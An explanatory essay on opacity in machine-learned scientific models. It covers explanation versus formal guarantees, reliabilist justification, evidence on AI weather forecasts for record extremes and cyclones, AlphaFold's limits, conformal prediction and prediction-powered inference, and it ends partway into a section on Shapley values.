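# Explainability and formal guarantees in AI-assisted scientific models

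## What is a black-box model, and what could replace it?

Scientists use models to work out things they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or the shape of a protein. More and more of these models come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large mathematical function until it fits recorded data. The resulting model can be very accurate even though nobody, including its makers, can follow how it gets from an input to an output. Such a model is called a black box, or an opaque model. In May 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, set out a programme to reduce science's dependence on black boxes. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that if the programme succeeds, people can use AI for scientific modelling and decision support "without ceding control to unexplainable 'black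 boxes'".

People can try to address the problems with black-box models in three ways: build models simple enough to read, have an opaque AI write such models for them, or keep the opaque model and prove that it has the properties they care about. Which of these helps depends on what exactly is wrong with a black box.

### Written models and fitted models

A scientific model represents some part of the world, and people use it to work out what they want to know from what they already know. Weather forecasters now run two very different kinds side by side. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), its Integrated Forecasting System has the laws of physics in its code. The system computes the atmosphere on a global grid with a spacing of 9 km. ECMWF trained its newer system, AIFS, on reconstructions of past weather to pick up statistical patterns in how the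 atmosphere behaves. For the version that issues a single forecast, the reconstructions covered 1979 to 2022.

According to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators of a rule-based program completely determine its predictions, while the creators of a learning program determine only how it will learn to make them.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how a neural network is trained. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, so that its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Researchers choose the number of units and the connections between them, which defines a family of functions f_w, one for each setting w of the weights. Training is the search for a good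 function in this family. The researchers start from initial weights, run the network on examples whose correct answer y they know, and measure the error, for instance as (y − f_w(x))². An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this many times. The researchers then test the network on examples they had held back. They accept it if it does well and otherwise change the settings and start again, without anyone deciding at any point what a particular weight should mean.

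A model can be a black box even when its weights are public. ECMWF lets anyone download the weights of AIFS. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters (the weights and other fitted numbers) and learned from nearly 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to NVIDIA. Its developers published the code, the training data and all of the parameters, as they report in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, so anyone can look up any parameter. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense. It still lacks an interpretation in terms of the thing it models.

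When a traditional equation gives a wrong result, scientists can often trace the error to one parameter and correct it there, and that parameter usually corresponds to some property of the system. Rathkopf (2025) writes in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that in a deep network, it is unclear whether individual parameters represent anything at all. Size is only part of the reason. Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that even in networks small enough for a person to inspect completely, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute. With patient work, researchers can identify some of what a network represents. The developers of Evo 2, for example, found internal patterns associated with known biological features, including the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, but this is still far from being able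 to trace how the model reaches a prediction.

### Epistemic opacity

Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists are puzzled by why a black-box model produces a particular output from a given input, and why some models perform so well on new data. Philosophers had a term for this kind of ignorance before deep learning became dominant. In 2004, Paul Humphreys called computer simulations "epistemically opaque" because most of the steps between their first and last states cannot be inspected directly.

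His later definition, which *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies to learned models, is relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what X may claim to know from the result. A short program is opaque in this sense to somebody who has not yet read it. A process is essentially opaque to X if X could never know all of those elements, given the sort of being X is. For a human, a computation with more steps than a lifetime has seconds is an example. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, builds on this stronger version. Boge and Paul Grünke add a further degree, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one at all could know in full.

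The definition does not specify which elements are relevant, and much of the later argument is about that. Emily Sullivan, whose work Beisbart and Räz review, holds that a black box may hide a good deal without harm. For example, someone using a program to compute factorials need not know its method. Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model connects to the thing it models. Boge thinks this does not go far enough, because users of a learned model also do not know what it has found in the data. He cites an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who worked with a network that sorts particle collisions into known and new kinds. The network failed when they removed information about the masses of short-lived intermediate particles from the data, so it had evidently been using those masses, which nobody had given it.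 The physicists could run this test because they already knew which quantity to remove, but researchers in less mature sciences may not know which quantities to try.

Other authors classify opacity by what is hidden. Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of how the code implements it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. A complete record of one AIFS run would be fairly easy to keep. But if we apply Creel's scheme as Duede does, we lack the rule that the network follows, and therefore any account of how the weights carry it out. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which concerns the finished function, from learning opacity, which concerns how the weights changed during training. They suspect that some learning opacity is permanent, because a network's sensitivity to its starting weights and training data is part of how it learns.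 Forecasters can mostly leave learning opacity to the people who will train the next version.

A model can be hidden from outsiders because its owner keeps it secret, or from everyone because it is too complex to follow. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closed to outsiders because a company owns it. Its documentation suggests that it is simple enough to follow, so publishing it would solve the problem. Evo 2 has been published but is still a black box because of its complexity.

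Models built without machine learning can also be opaque. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to interpret Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. People wrote these simulations from known physics. None of them reproduces all the observed values, and the astronomers do not know which assumption to change, or whether the measurements are at fault. A model written by hand is therefore not necessarily readable. Here, a model is readable if a competent person can follow how it reaches its output, whether it is an equation, a short list of rules or well-documented code.

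### Explanation and guarantee

An explanation of a model's output is an account of why the input led to that output and not another. A readable model contains its own explanation, but for an opaque one, researchers use a separate method after training to construct a post-hoc explanation. Beisbart and Räz mention two common kinds. One is a map that highlights the parts of an image to which the classification was most sensitive. The other is a simple model that imitates the opaque one, at least for inputs similar to a given case. A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, which is far from certain.

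A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification defines precisely what property the system must have, often that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in an acceptable set S. Unlike an explanation of why a system produced an output, which usually concerns one case, a guarantee establishes that a property always holds, without necessarily showing why. A weaker, statistical guarantee limits the rate of error over many cases and depends on how researchers sampled the data.

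One can have either without the other. Duede offers linear regression as a model that people can take in directly, since each of its terms stands for something observed. Suppose an agronomist fits the line

yield = −1 + 0.01 × rainfall,

with yield in tonnes per hectare and rainfall in millimetres. Anyone can explain a prediction of 3 tonnes: there were 400 mm of rain, and each 100 mm adds a tonne. But the line carries no guarantee, even of common sense. At 50 mm it predicts a harvest of minus half a tonne. Its simplicity makes the fault easy to find and easy to fence off, for one can prove in a line that between 100 and 800 mm the prediction stays between 0 and 7 tonnes. That proof is an addition to the model, though, and it concerns the predictions. The harvest may still disappoint.

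For a guarantee without an explanation, take a neural network that controls a power grid. A direct proof that the network keeps the grid stable may be out of reach, so Ammann proposes to look for a certificate, an object that is hard to find but easy to check and that establishes the property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function. Let x be the state of the grid, x\* the state in which it should settle, and F(x) the state one moment later with the network in charge. A Lyapunov function V is a continuous function that is zero at x\* and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

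V(F(x)) < V(x)

for every state x other than x\* in some closed and bounded region where V(x) ≤ c. One can picture V as height in a bowl. Each step leads downhill, so the state can never climb out of the region, and if F is continuous it must approach x\*. An AI may have found V by a search that nobody could follow. That does not matter, provided the inequality holds, and a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, can confirm that it does. An engineer with this certificate knows that the grid will settle, as far as F describes the real grid. Asked why the network throttled one power station at noon, the same engineer would have no answer.

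Explanations and proofs also reveal different faults. Ratti describes a network that sorts medical images into cancer and no cancer using non-medical information present in the images. A faithful explanation would expose this fault, but a proof that small changes to the pixels never alter the diagnosis might still succeed despite it. Ratti also notes that scientists may be able to trace fully how a method works and still find that it does not meet their standards.

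ARIA's sentence conflates explainability with control. ARIA objects that black boxes are unexplainable, but the programme's tools are for formal modelling and proof. Proof can restore a good deal of control over an opaque system without making it any more explainable. Only the modelling can answer the objection as worded, and only if people can read the resulting models.

### Where the black box sits

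How much explanation or proof a scientist needs also depends on what the opaque system is used for. Sometimes the system serves as the scientific model. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures, while Boge counts roughly 300,000 known from experiment. For nearly all of these proteins, the network's output is itself the scientific claim. Beisbart considers it fair to say that the network's track record justifies believing its next prediction. Duede is less comfortable with this, because someone ought to be able to examine the reasons for an output that stands as a finding, and here the reasons are the workings of an opaque network.

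A track record is also evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network trained to estimate the density of matter in the universe from a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10 per cent for galaxies from the family of simulated universes it was trained on, but failed for galaxies from another family. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is later used on. Because the network is opaque, it is hard to tell why it failed.

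In other cases, the black box is one step in a longer chain of inference, and other steps can check its output. To find asteroid trails in the Hubble space telescope's archive, astronomers trained a classifier on 1,488 trails that volunteers had marked. The classifier flagged 2,487 new candidates in the full archive, and the astronomers inspected these themselves and confirmed 1,701. Because of this inspection, it did not matter much that nobody knew why the classifier had picked them, though inspecting the candidates could not reveal trails that the classifier had missed. Similarly, in α-DPI, a method for measuring black holes, a network proposes values for features such as the diameter of the bright ring, and a conventional statistical step tests them against the telescope data. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that in such a setting scientists can establish reliability without opening the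 black box, if they test the method where the answers are already known or compare it with independent methods. Relying on a component therefore largely means relying on the checks around it, and without those checks the user has only the component's track record.

The third possibility is that the black box produced or suggested the model but plays no part in its use. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity, the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and a sensitivity analysis singled out three of the measurements. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, which had to be justified by a proof that did not rely on the network's accuracy. Duede concludes that opacity does no harm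 as long as the network's output is used only to suggest where to look.

That condition is easier to meet in mathematics than in programming. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can read code, test it and prove theorems about it, so in principle nobody has to trust its author. But by Humphreys's definition, a program that no one has read is opaque to everyone who uses it. Unlike the opacity of a network's weights, this opacity is not essential, because a competent person with enough time could remove it. The definition doesn't cover the practical question of whether anyone will spend that time when the code takes so much less time to write than to read.

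## When can a prediction be trusted without opening the model?

Schneider (2026) argues in *Headlines and inside stories* that whether a black box may supply a prediction depends on how easily people can check it. Schneider, a climate scientist at the California Institute of Technology, wrote the essay during a debate over an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equation of fluid flow. He distinguishes two roles of science: episteme, the explanatory understanding people want for its own sake, and techne, the craft of predicting and making. When people can check predictions quickly, techne does not need episteme. For example, anyone can compare an opaque weather forecast with the next day's weather, and biologists can compare AlphaFold's protein shapes with shapes measured in the laboratory.

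Other predictions have to guide action long before anyone can check them. An engineer who sizes a storm drain today needs to know how heavy the worst rainfall will be decades from now. An aircraft maker can test an aircraft in flight only after building it. For these cases, Schneider asks for an auditable causal chain from the assumptions and input data to the predicted outcome. In aircraft design, computational fluid dynamics provides much of that chain. It solves the equations of flow numerically, established theory describes when these solutions converge to the right answer, and engineers can test each link separately and know where it stops being valid.

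Taken literally, Schneider's criterion would also rule out weather forecasts, because people act on a storm warning before the storm arrives. *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) describes a neural network that has predicted dangerous drops in water temperature on the Texas coast since the late 2000s. When it forecasts a cold spell, now up to 120 hours ahead, barge operators voluntarily stop sailing and volunteers prepare to rescue stunned sea turtles. Nobody can check that forecast in time, but people have checked its earlier forecasts. The criterion should therefore allow a black box where people have already checked many predictions of the same kind, though most of the disagreement is about what counts as the same kind.

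### Reliabilism

Philosophers have long argued that a good record can justify belief without an explanation. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. People need not know how their eyes work to be justified in believing what they see. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They agree that simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense but argue that scientists may still believe the results of a reliable simulation. As evidence of reliability, they accept tests of the code and comparisons with data, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert judgement.

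A long enough record of correct predictions can show, without opening the model, that its error rate is probably low. If a model errs with probability p on each case, independently, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, that chance is about 5 per cent, so someone who has seen 300 successes and no failures can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. This assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the 300.

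Critics of reliabilism have challenged this assumption because any single prediction belongs to many classes at once. A forecast of 44 °C for Paris is one of all the forecasts that a system has issued, one of its summer forecasts, and perhaps one of its few forecasts of temperatures that Paris has never had. The system may be reliable in the first class and unreliable in the last. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem, and they doubted that reliabilists had any principled way to choose the class. A scientist can often see which differences between cases matter to a readable model's output, but has to guess at the differences and test them when the model is opaque.

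Laurence BonJour raised a different objection with the story of Norman, a clairvoyant who is reliable but has no evidence that he is. Most people hesitate to call Norman's beliefs justified. Durán and Formanek largely avoid this problem because they require evidence of reliability, not just reliability itself. However, their list of evidence suits simulations better than trained networks. A programmer can test whether a simulation solves its equations correctly, but a network has no equations of the atmosphere to compare it with, so the evidence for its reliability comes mostly from comparison with data.

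A third worry is that answers may be hard to check. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) argues that an answer is fragile when nobody can survey the steps behind it, because somebody very skilled must then check it, and checking gets harder as understanding of the field declines. This is a serious concern at the research frontier, but it matters much less where measurements can check the answer. Comparing a forecast with a thermometer reading is just as easy when nobody understands the forecast. Hullman's *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026) recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which an AI finds a cancer treatment and no human understands how. A reliabilist can accept even this treatment, because it passed its clinical trials.

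### Weather forecasts and broken records

Meteorologists can check forecasts every day, so weather is the most favourable case for Schneider's argument. ECMWF (2025) put an ensemble version of its learned system AIFS into operation on 1 July 2025. The ensemble is a set of 51 forecasts that start or develop slightly differently. If 10 forecasts in an ensemble of 50 predict a temperature above 40 °C tomorrow, the forecast probability of passing 40 °C is 20 per cent.

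Forecasters score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and let x be the temperature that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and in the long run a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the true probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, computed it for temperatures over land throughout 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25 per cent lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and another learned ensemble, WeatherGen, was 17 per cent lower. A standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble brought 14 per cent.

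But averages over a whole year contain very few extreme events. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a place broke its own 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell at each time separately. They compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models mostly did better over the whole year, but HRES did better on the records at nearly every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues inferred that these models have a soft cap near the most extreme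 value in their training data, while physical laws continue to apply beyond it.

Two groups replied in October 2026 that the growing error does not show a cap. Each of the three learned models issues a single forecast. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, as they did with GraphCast, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow will bring either 36 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, in a place where the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 39 °C has an expected squared error of 9, whereas 42 °C has one of (36 + 0)/2 = 18. The best single forecast by this measure is 39 °C, which is 3 degrees too low every time the record is broken. The developers of Pangu-Weather and Fuxi minimised absolute error, which favours the median outcome, and a median also understates rare extremes. If an evaluator looks only at record days, even a perfect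 forecaster of averages will seem unable to exceed the record, and the shortfall will be larger for more extreme days. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, conclude that this underprediction would appear whether or not a model can extrapolate.

This explains the bias but not necessarily the ranking, because HRES still performed best when Zhang and colleagues selected cases by what the models forecast instead of by what happened. However, they followed the common practice of judging the learned models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES against ECMWF's own operational estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when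 judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against ECMWF's operational estimate. For wind records, HRES had the smaller errors with either reference. Checking a forecast is therefore less simple than Schneider's example suggests, because the gridded "observations" come partly from a physics-based model, and the choice between two good versions of them can reverse the ranking.

A fairer test compares the probabilities that each system gave to a record before it was broken. To compare single-forecast models, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) recalibrated them all in the same way. It found that the learned models, especially GraphCast and Fuxi, carried the most information about extremes in most settings. Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles directly. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were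 above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. After statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent, so many of its misses occurred because its members' forecasts were too close together. It still scored worse than the learned ensembles on the probability of a record. Comparisons with weather stations gave the same result.

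Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far beyond the old record the learned models' advantage lasts by raising the threshold in steps of the local standard deviation of monthly extremes. In forecasts two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18 to 34 per cent at the heat record itself and by 55 to 62 per cent at two standard deviations beyond it. The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears because only 28 cases went that far and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. The physics-based ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage because the records came from ERA5, on which the learned models had trained. Wind results were mixed, and one small learned model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

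The evidence that models generally cannot predict heat above the old record has become weak, though both ensemble studies cover a single year. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic models as well. Even a clear success on local records would leave part of the question open, because a record in one town may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data.

### Cyclones missing from the training data

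Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made sure that their test cases were new. They deleted every sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals from the training data of the learned model FourCastNet, which roughly removes all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then retrained the model on the rest and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. To separate the effect of removing strong storms from the effect of having less data, they trained another version after deleting the same number of samples at random while keeping the strong storms. They trained each version five times with different starting weights.

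The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, although somewhat too weakly, but the version trained without them failed. All its forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 showed the storm weakening at first, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, while a Category 5 storm falls below 970. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version weakened it towards the range in that data. Yet it was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather across the globe and on weaker cyclones. The usual scores would therefore have given no reason to prefer one version to another, and nothing in the forecasts themselves showed that they were unreliable.

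Some learning carried over between oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model still forecast intensification in that ocean. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as with full data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their central pressure is just as low, because a different mechanism drives them. So in judging whether two cases are of the same kind, shared physics matters more than location or the value of one variable. A forecaster who relies only on the record may not know which similarities matter.

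FourCastNet issues single forecasts, and none of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats this deletion experiment on the newer ensembles. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these ensembles, whose training data included strong storms, on 178 cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble were within 10 per cent of the reference on average. ECMWF found a similar weakness for rain during Storm Hans in April 2025, when up to 446 mm fell on the southern Alps in a day. Both of its ensembles forecast too little rain at the peaks, and AIFS fell further short, perhaps because its grid, with a spacing of about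 30 km, is coarser. An emergency planner could reasonably use the learned model to forecast a cyclone's track and the physics-based one to forecast its peak winds.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2's record is easier to interpret because laboratories measure protein structures independently of it. In the 2020 round of a structure-prediction competition, entrants predicted protein shapes that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Its developers reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in backbone positions, compared with 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Reliabilists want this kind of evidence because nobody could have fitted the model to the unpublished structures.

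AlphaFold 2 also outputs a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100 for each amino acid in a protein. The score is the network's own estimate of how well the predicted distances to neighbouring atoms will match the measured ones. Its developers treat scores above 90 as very high confidence, and scores below 50 often mark stretches that have no fixed shape. In their predictions for human proteins, 36 per cent of amino acids scored above 90 and 58 per cent above 70. A biologist can therefore rely on the predicted structure where scores are high and disregard it where they are low, without knowing how the network produced it.

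A confidence score is an output of the black box, so it needs checking too. In 2024, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predicted protein structures with experimental measurements. Even where confidence was highest, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about 10 per cent of these highest-confidence predictions had errors serious enough to spoil detailed work such as drug design. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. Beisbart cites the same study for the claim that a high fraction of the predictions is very accurate. Both descriptions fit the data, and which one matters depends on how the structure will be used. The checks also come mostly from proteins that laboratories can isolate and measure, which are not a random sample of the 200 million predicted ones.

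AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict how a protein binds other molecules, including drugs. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether such models had learned the physics of binding. They altered the pocket where an enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one test they replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the space. After either change, ATP should no longer bind there in the same way. AlphaFold 3 and three comparable models mostly still placed it in the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. Also in 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues tested models of this type on structures published after the models were trained, and found that accuracy dropped as the structures became less similar to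 the training examples.

These models seem to depend more on resemblance to known complexes than on the forces between atoms. This does little harm when a chemist asks about a drug and a protein much like those in the database, but it matters a great deal when the chemist asks whether a mutation will stop the drug from binding, because the answer depends on a change that the models tend to ignore.

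### Statistical guarantees without a view inside

So far, judging whether a record is good enough has been informal. Two statistical methods turn a record into a guarantee without requiring any knowledge of how the model works.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, puts a margin of error around each prediction. Suppose a forecaster wants intervals that contain the true temperature 90 per cent of the time. The forecaster takes 99 past cases that played no part in training and works out the size of the model's error in each. The 90th smallest error is the margin. If it is 2.1 degrees and the model now predicts 31.0 °C, the interval runs from 28.9 to 33.1 °C.

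The reason is a matter of counting. Together with the new case there are 100 errors, and if the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, and the probability of that is 10 per cent. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

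k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. A poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one but pays for it with a wider margin. Stricter guarantees need more cases: an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 of them.

This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but consecutive days of weather satisfy it only roughly at best, so a margin calculated in spring may not suit August. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 10 days in 1,000 break a heat record, 90% intervals can miss on all 10 and still cover the promised 900 days. Intervals that are reliable on record days have to be calibrated on record days, which are rare.

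Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a change in the climate or the instruments doubles their spread. An interval that used to cover 90 per cent of cases then covers about 59 per cent. The calculation does not reveal the drop, because it still uses the same 99 old errors. If statisticians know how the mix of cases has changed, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another procedure, which widens the next interval if the last one missed and narrows it slightly if it did not. Over time the error rate approaches the target even under a shift. But the procedure needs a continuing supply of outcomes, so it works only under Schneider's condition that checks are quick.

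Often scientists want a fact about a whole population and have little interest in any single prediction. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. To estimate an average, let f be the model, let X̃₁ to X̃_N be the cases with predictions only, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the cases for which somebody has also measured the true values Y₁ to Yₙ. The estimate is

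θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ].

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the model's average error on the measured cases, and subtracting it removes the bias.

Suppose a network estimates from satellite images whether a plot of land has lost its forest. Its predictions average 0.30 over 10,000 plots. Field crews visit 500 other plots and find that the predictions there are 0.04 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, or about 26 per cent of the land.

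The combined method can make the estimate more precise. The variance of the estimate is roughly σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions and σ_e that of the errors. From the 500 visits alone, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.26 would extend about 0.038 on either side. If σ_f is 0.4 and σ_e is 0.2, the combined method reduces this to about 0.019. If the network is useless, its errors vary at least as much as the measurements, so the predictions bring no benefit, but the interval remains valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to AlphaFold's predictions, among other examples, to study how a common chemical modification of proteins relates to stretches without a fixed shape.

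This method relies on the measured cases coming from the same population as the rest. Suppose the crews visited only plots near roads, while most of the 10,000 plots are remote and the network's predictions for those are 0.10 too high. The true figure is then close to 0.20, but the method gives 0.26, with an interval from about 0.24 to 0.28. More satellite images would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true figure. Sending the crews to randomly chosen plots would solve the problem, and this is usually feasible for forests.

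### Climate projection

Nobody can measure a random sample of outcomes for the climate of the 2060s. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) stresses that climate projection is a different problem from weather forecasting at longer lead times. A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere and follows it for days, while a climate projection estimates how the statistics of the weather will respond to a cause, such as a carbon dioxide concentration never measured in the air. Governments also want to compare a future with high emissions to one with low emissions, and only one of them will happen.

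Long-range climate projections can be checked against few past cases. The training data for the weather model AIFS cover about 16,000 days but only one 40-year period, so in that sense a 40-year projection has only one past case to be checked against, from a time of milder warming. Researchers can test a learned climate model against physics-based simulations of a warmer world, but they then rely on those simulations being right. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, simulates the present climate well, but its developers reported in 2024 that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

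Schneider's case for an auditable chain is strongest here. Physics-based climate models build in the conservation of energy and mass, which will hold in 2065 as it does now, and modellers have learned from decades of use where these models fall short (Higgs, 2026). The chain still has weak links. A climate model cannot resolve individual clouds, so modellers represent their effects with simplified formulas, called parameterisations, and adjust these to observations. Zelinka and colleagues found in 2020 that 27 models of the then newest generation predicted between 1.8 and 5.6 degrees of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. People could audit all of these models, but at most a few can have been close to right. An auditable chain lets scientists look for the link that causes such a disagreement, even though it does not make the projections accurate, and in this case they traced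 much of the disagreement to clouds.

In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, the philosopher O'Loughlin (2026) argues that trust in climate models, AI-driven or not, rests on component-level understanding, which is the ability to trace a model's good or bad behavior to a particular part. When one American climate model turned out to be unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide, scientists could examine the effect of its new treatment of cloud droplets. This kind of understanding lets them answer questions about what would have happened if a part had been different. They can answer fewer of these questions by comparing only inputs and outputs.

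O'Loughlin can apply the idea to neural networks because the components need not be single weights. Researchers have traced instability in learned models to layers without physical constraints and to representations of the globe that do not suit a sphere. To improve physical consistency in version 2 of its learned ensemble, ECMWF bounded certain variables, using the kind of limit that keeps rainfall from going negative. A developer can remove such a bound, run the model again and see what changes. This test provides more than a track record does, but less than Schneider asks for. Knowing what one part does helps a developer decide where to look after a failure, but the rest of the network may still contain a regularity that held in the training data and will not hold in a warmer world.

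The most practical compromise may be to keep the physical model and replace only some of its components with learned ones. Zhang and colleagues mention hybrid models in which a network replaces one parameterisation inside a physical climate model. Scientists can test the network on that narrow task, for instance against detailed simulations of clouds in warmer air, while the equations around it continue to conserve energy. NeuralGCM's difficulty with future climates shows that a physical core does not guarantee success, but it does limit what needs checking to a component that can be checked with existing methods.

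## What does an explanation of a trained model tell us about the world?

Biologists can use the protein structures AlphaFold predicts without learning any new biology from the network itself, but some scientists want to learn from such models too. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, takes the success of learned models in weather forecasting and protein folding as a sign that they have picked up patterns people do not know about. Extracting these patterns might teach researchers something about the atmosphere or about proteins. To learn this, researchers would need a correct description of what the model computes, and then a reason to think the world works the same way.

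### Shapley values

Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to one particular output. The method SHAP borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's input features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all the others take values from a baseline, often the training data. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

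φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in the output when i joins the set. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

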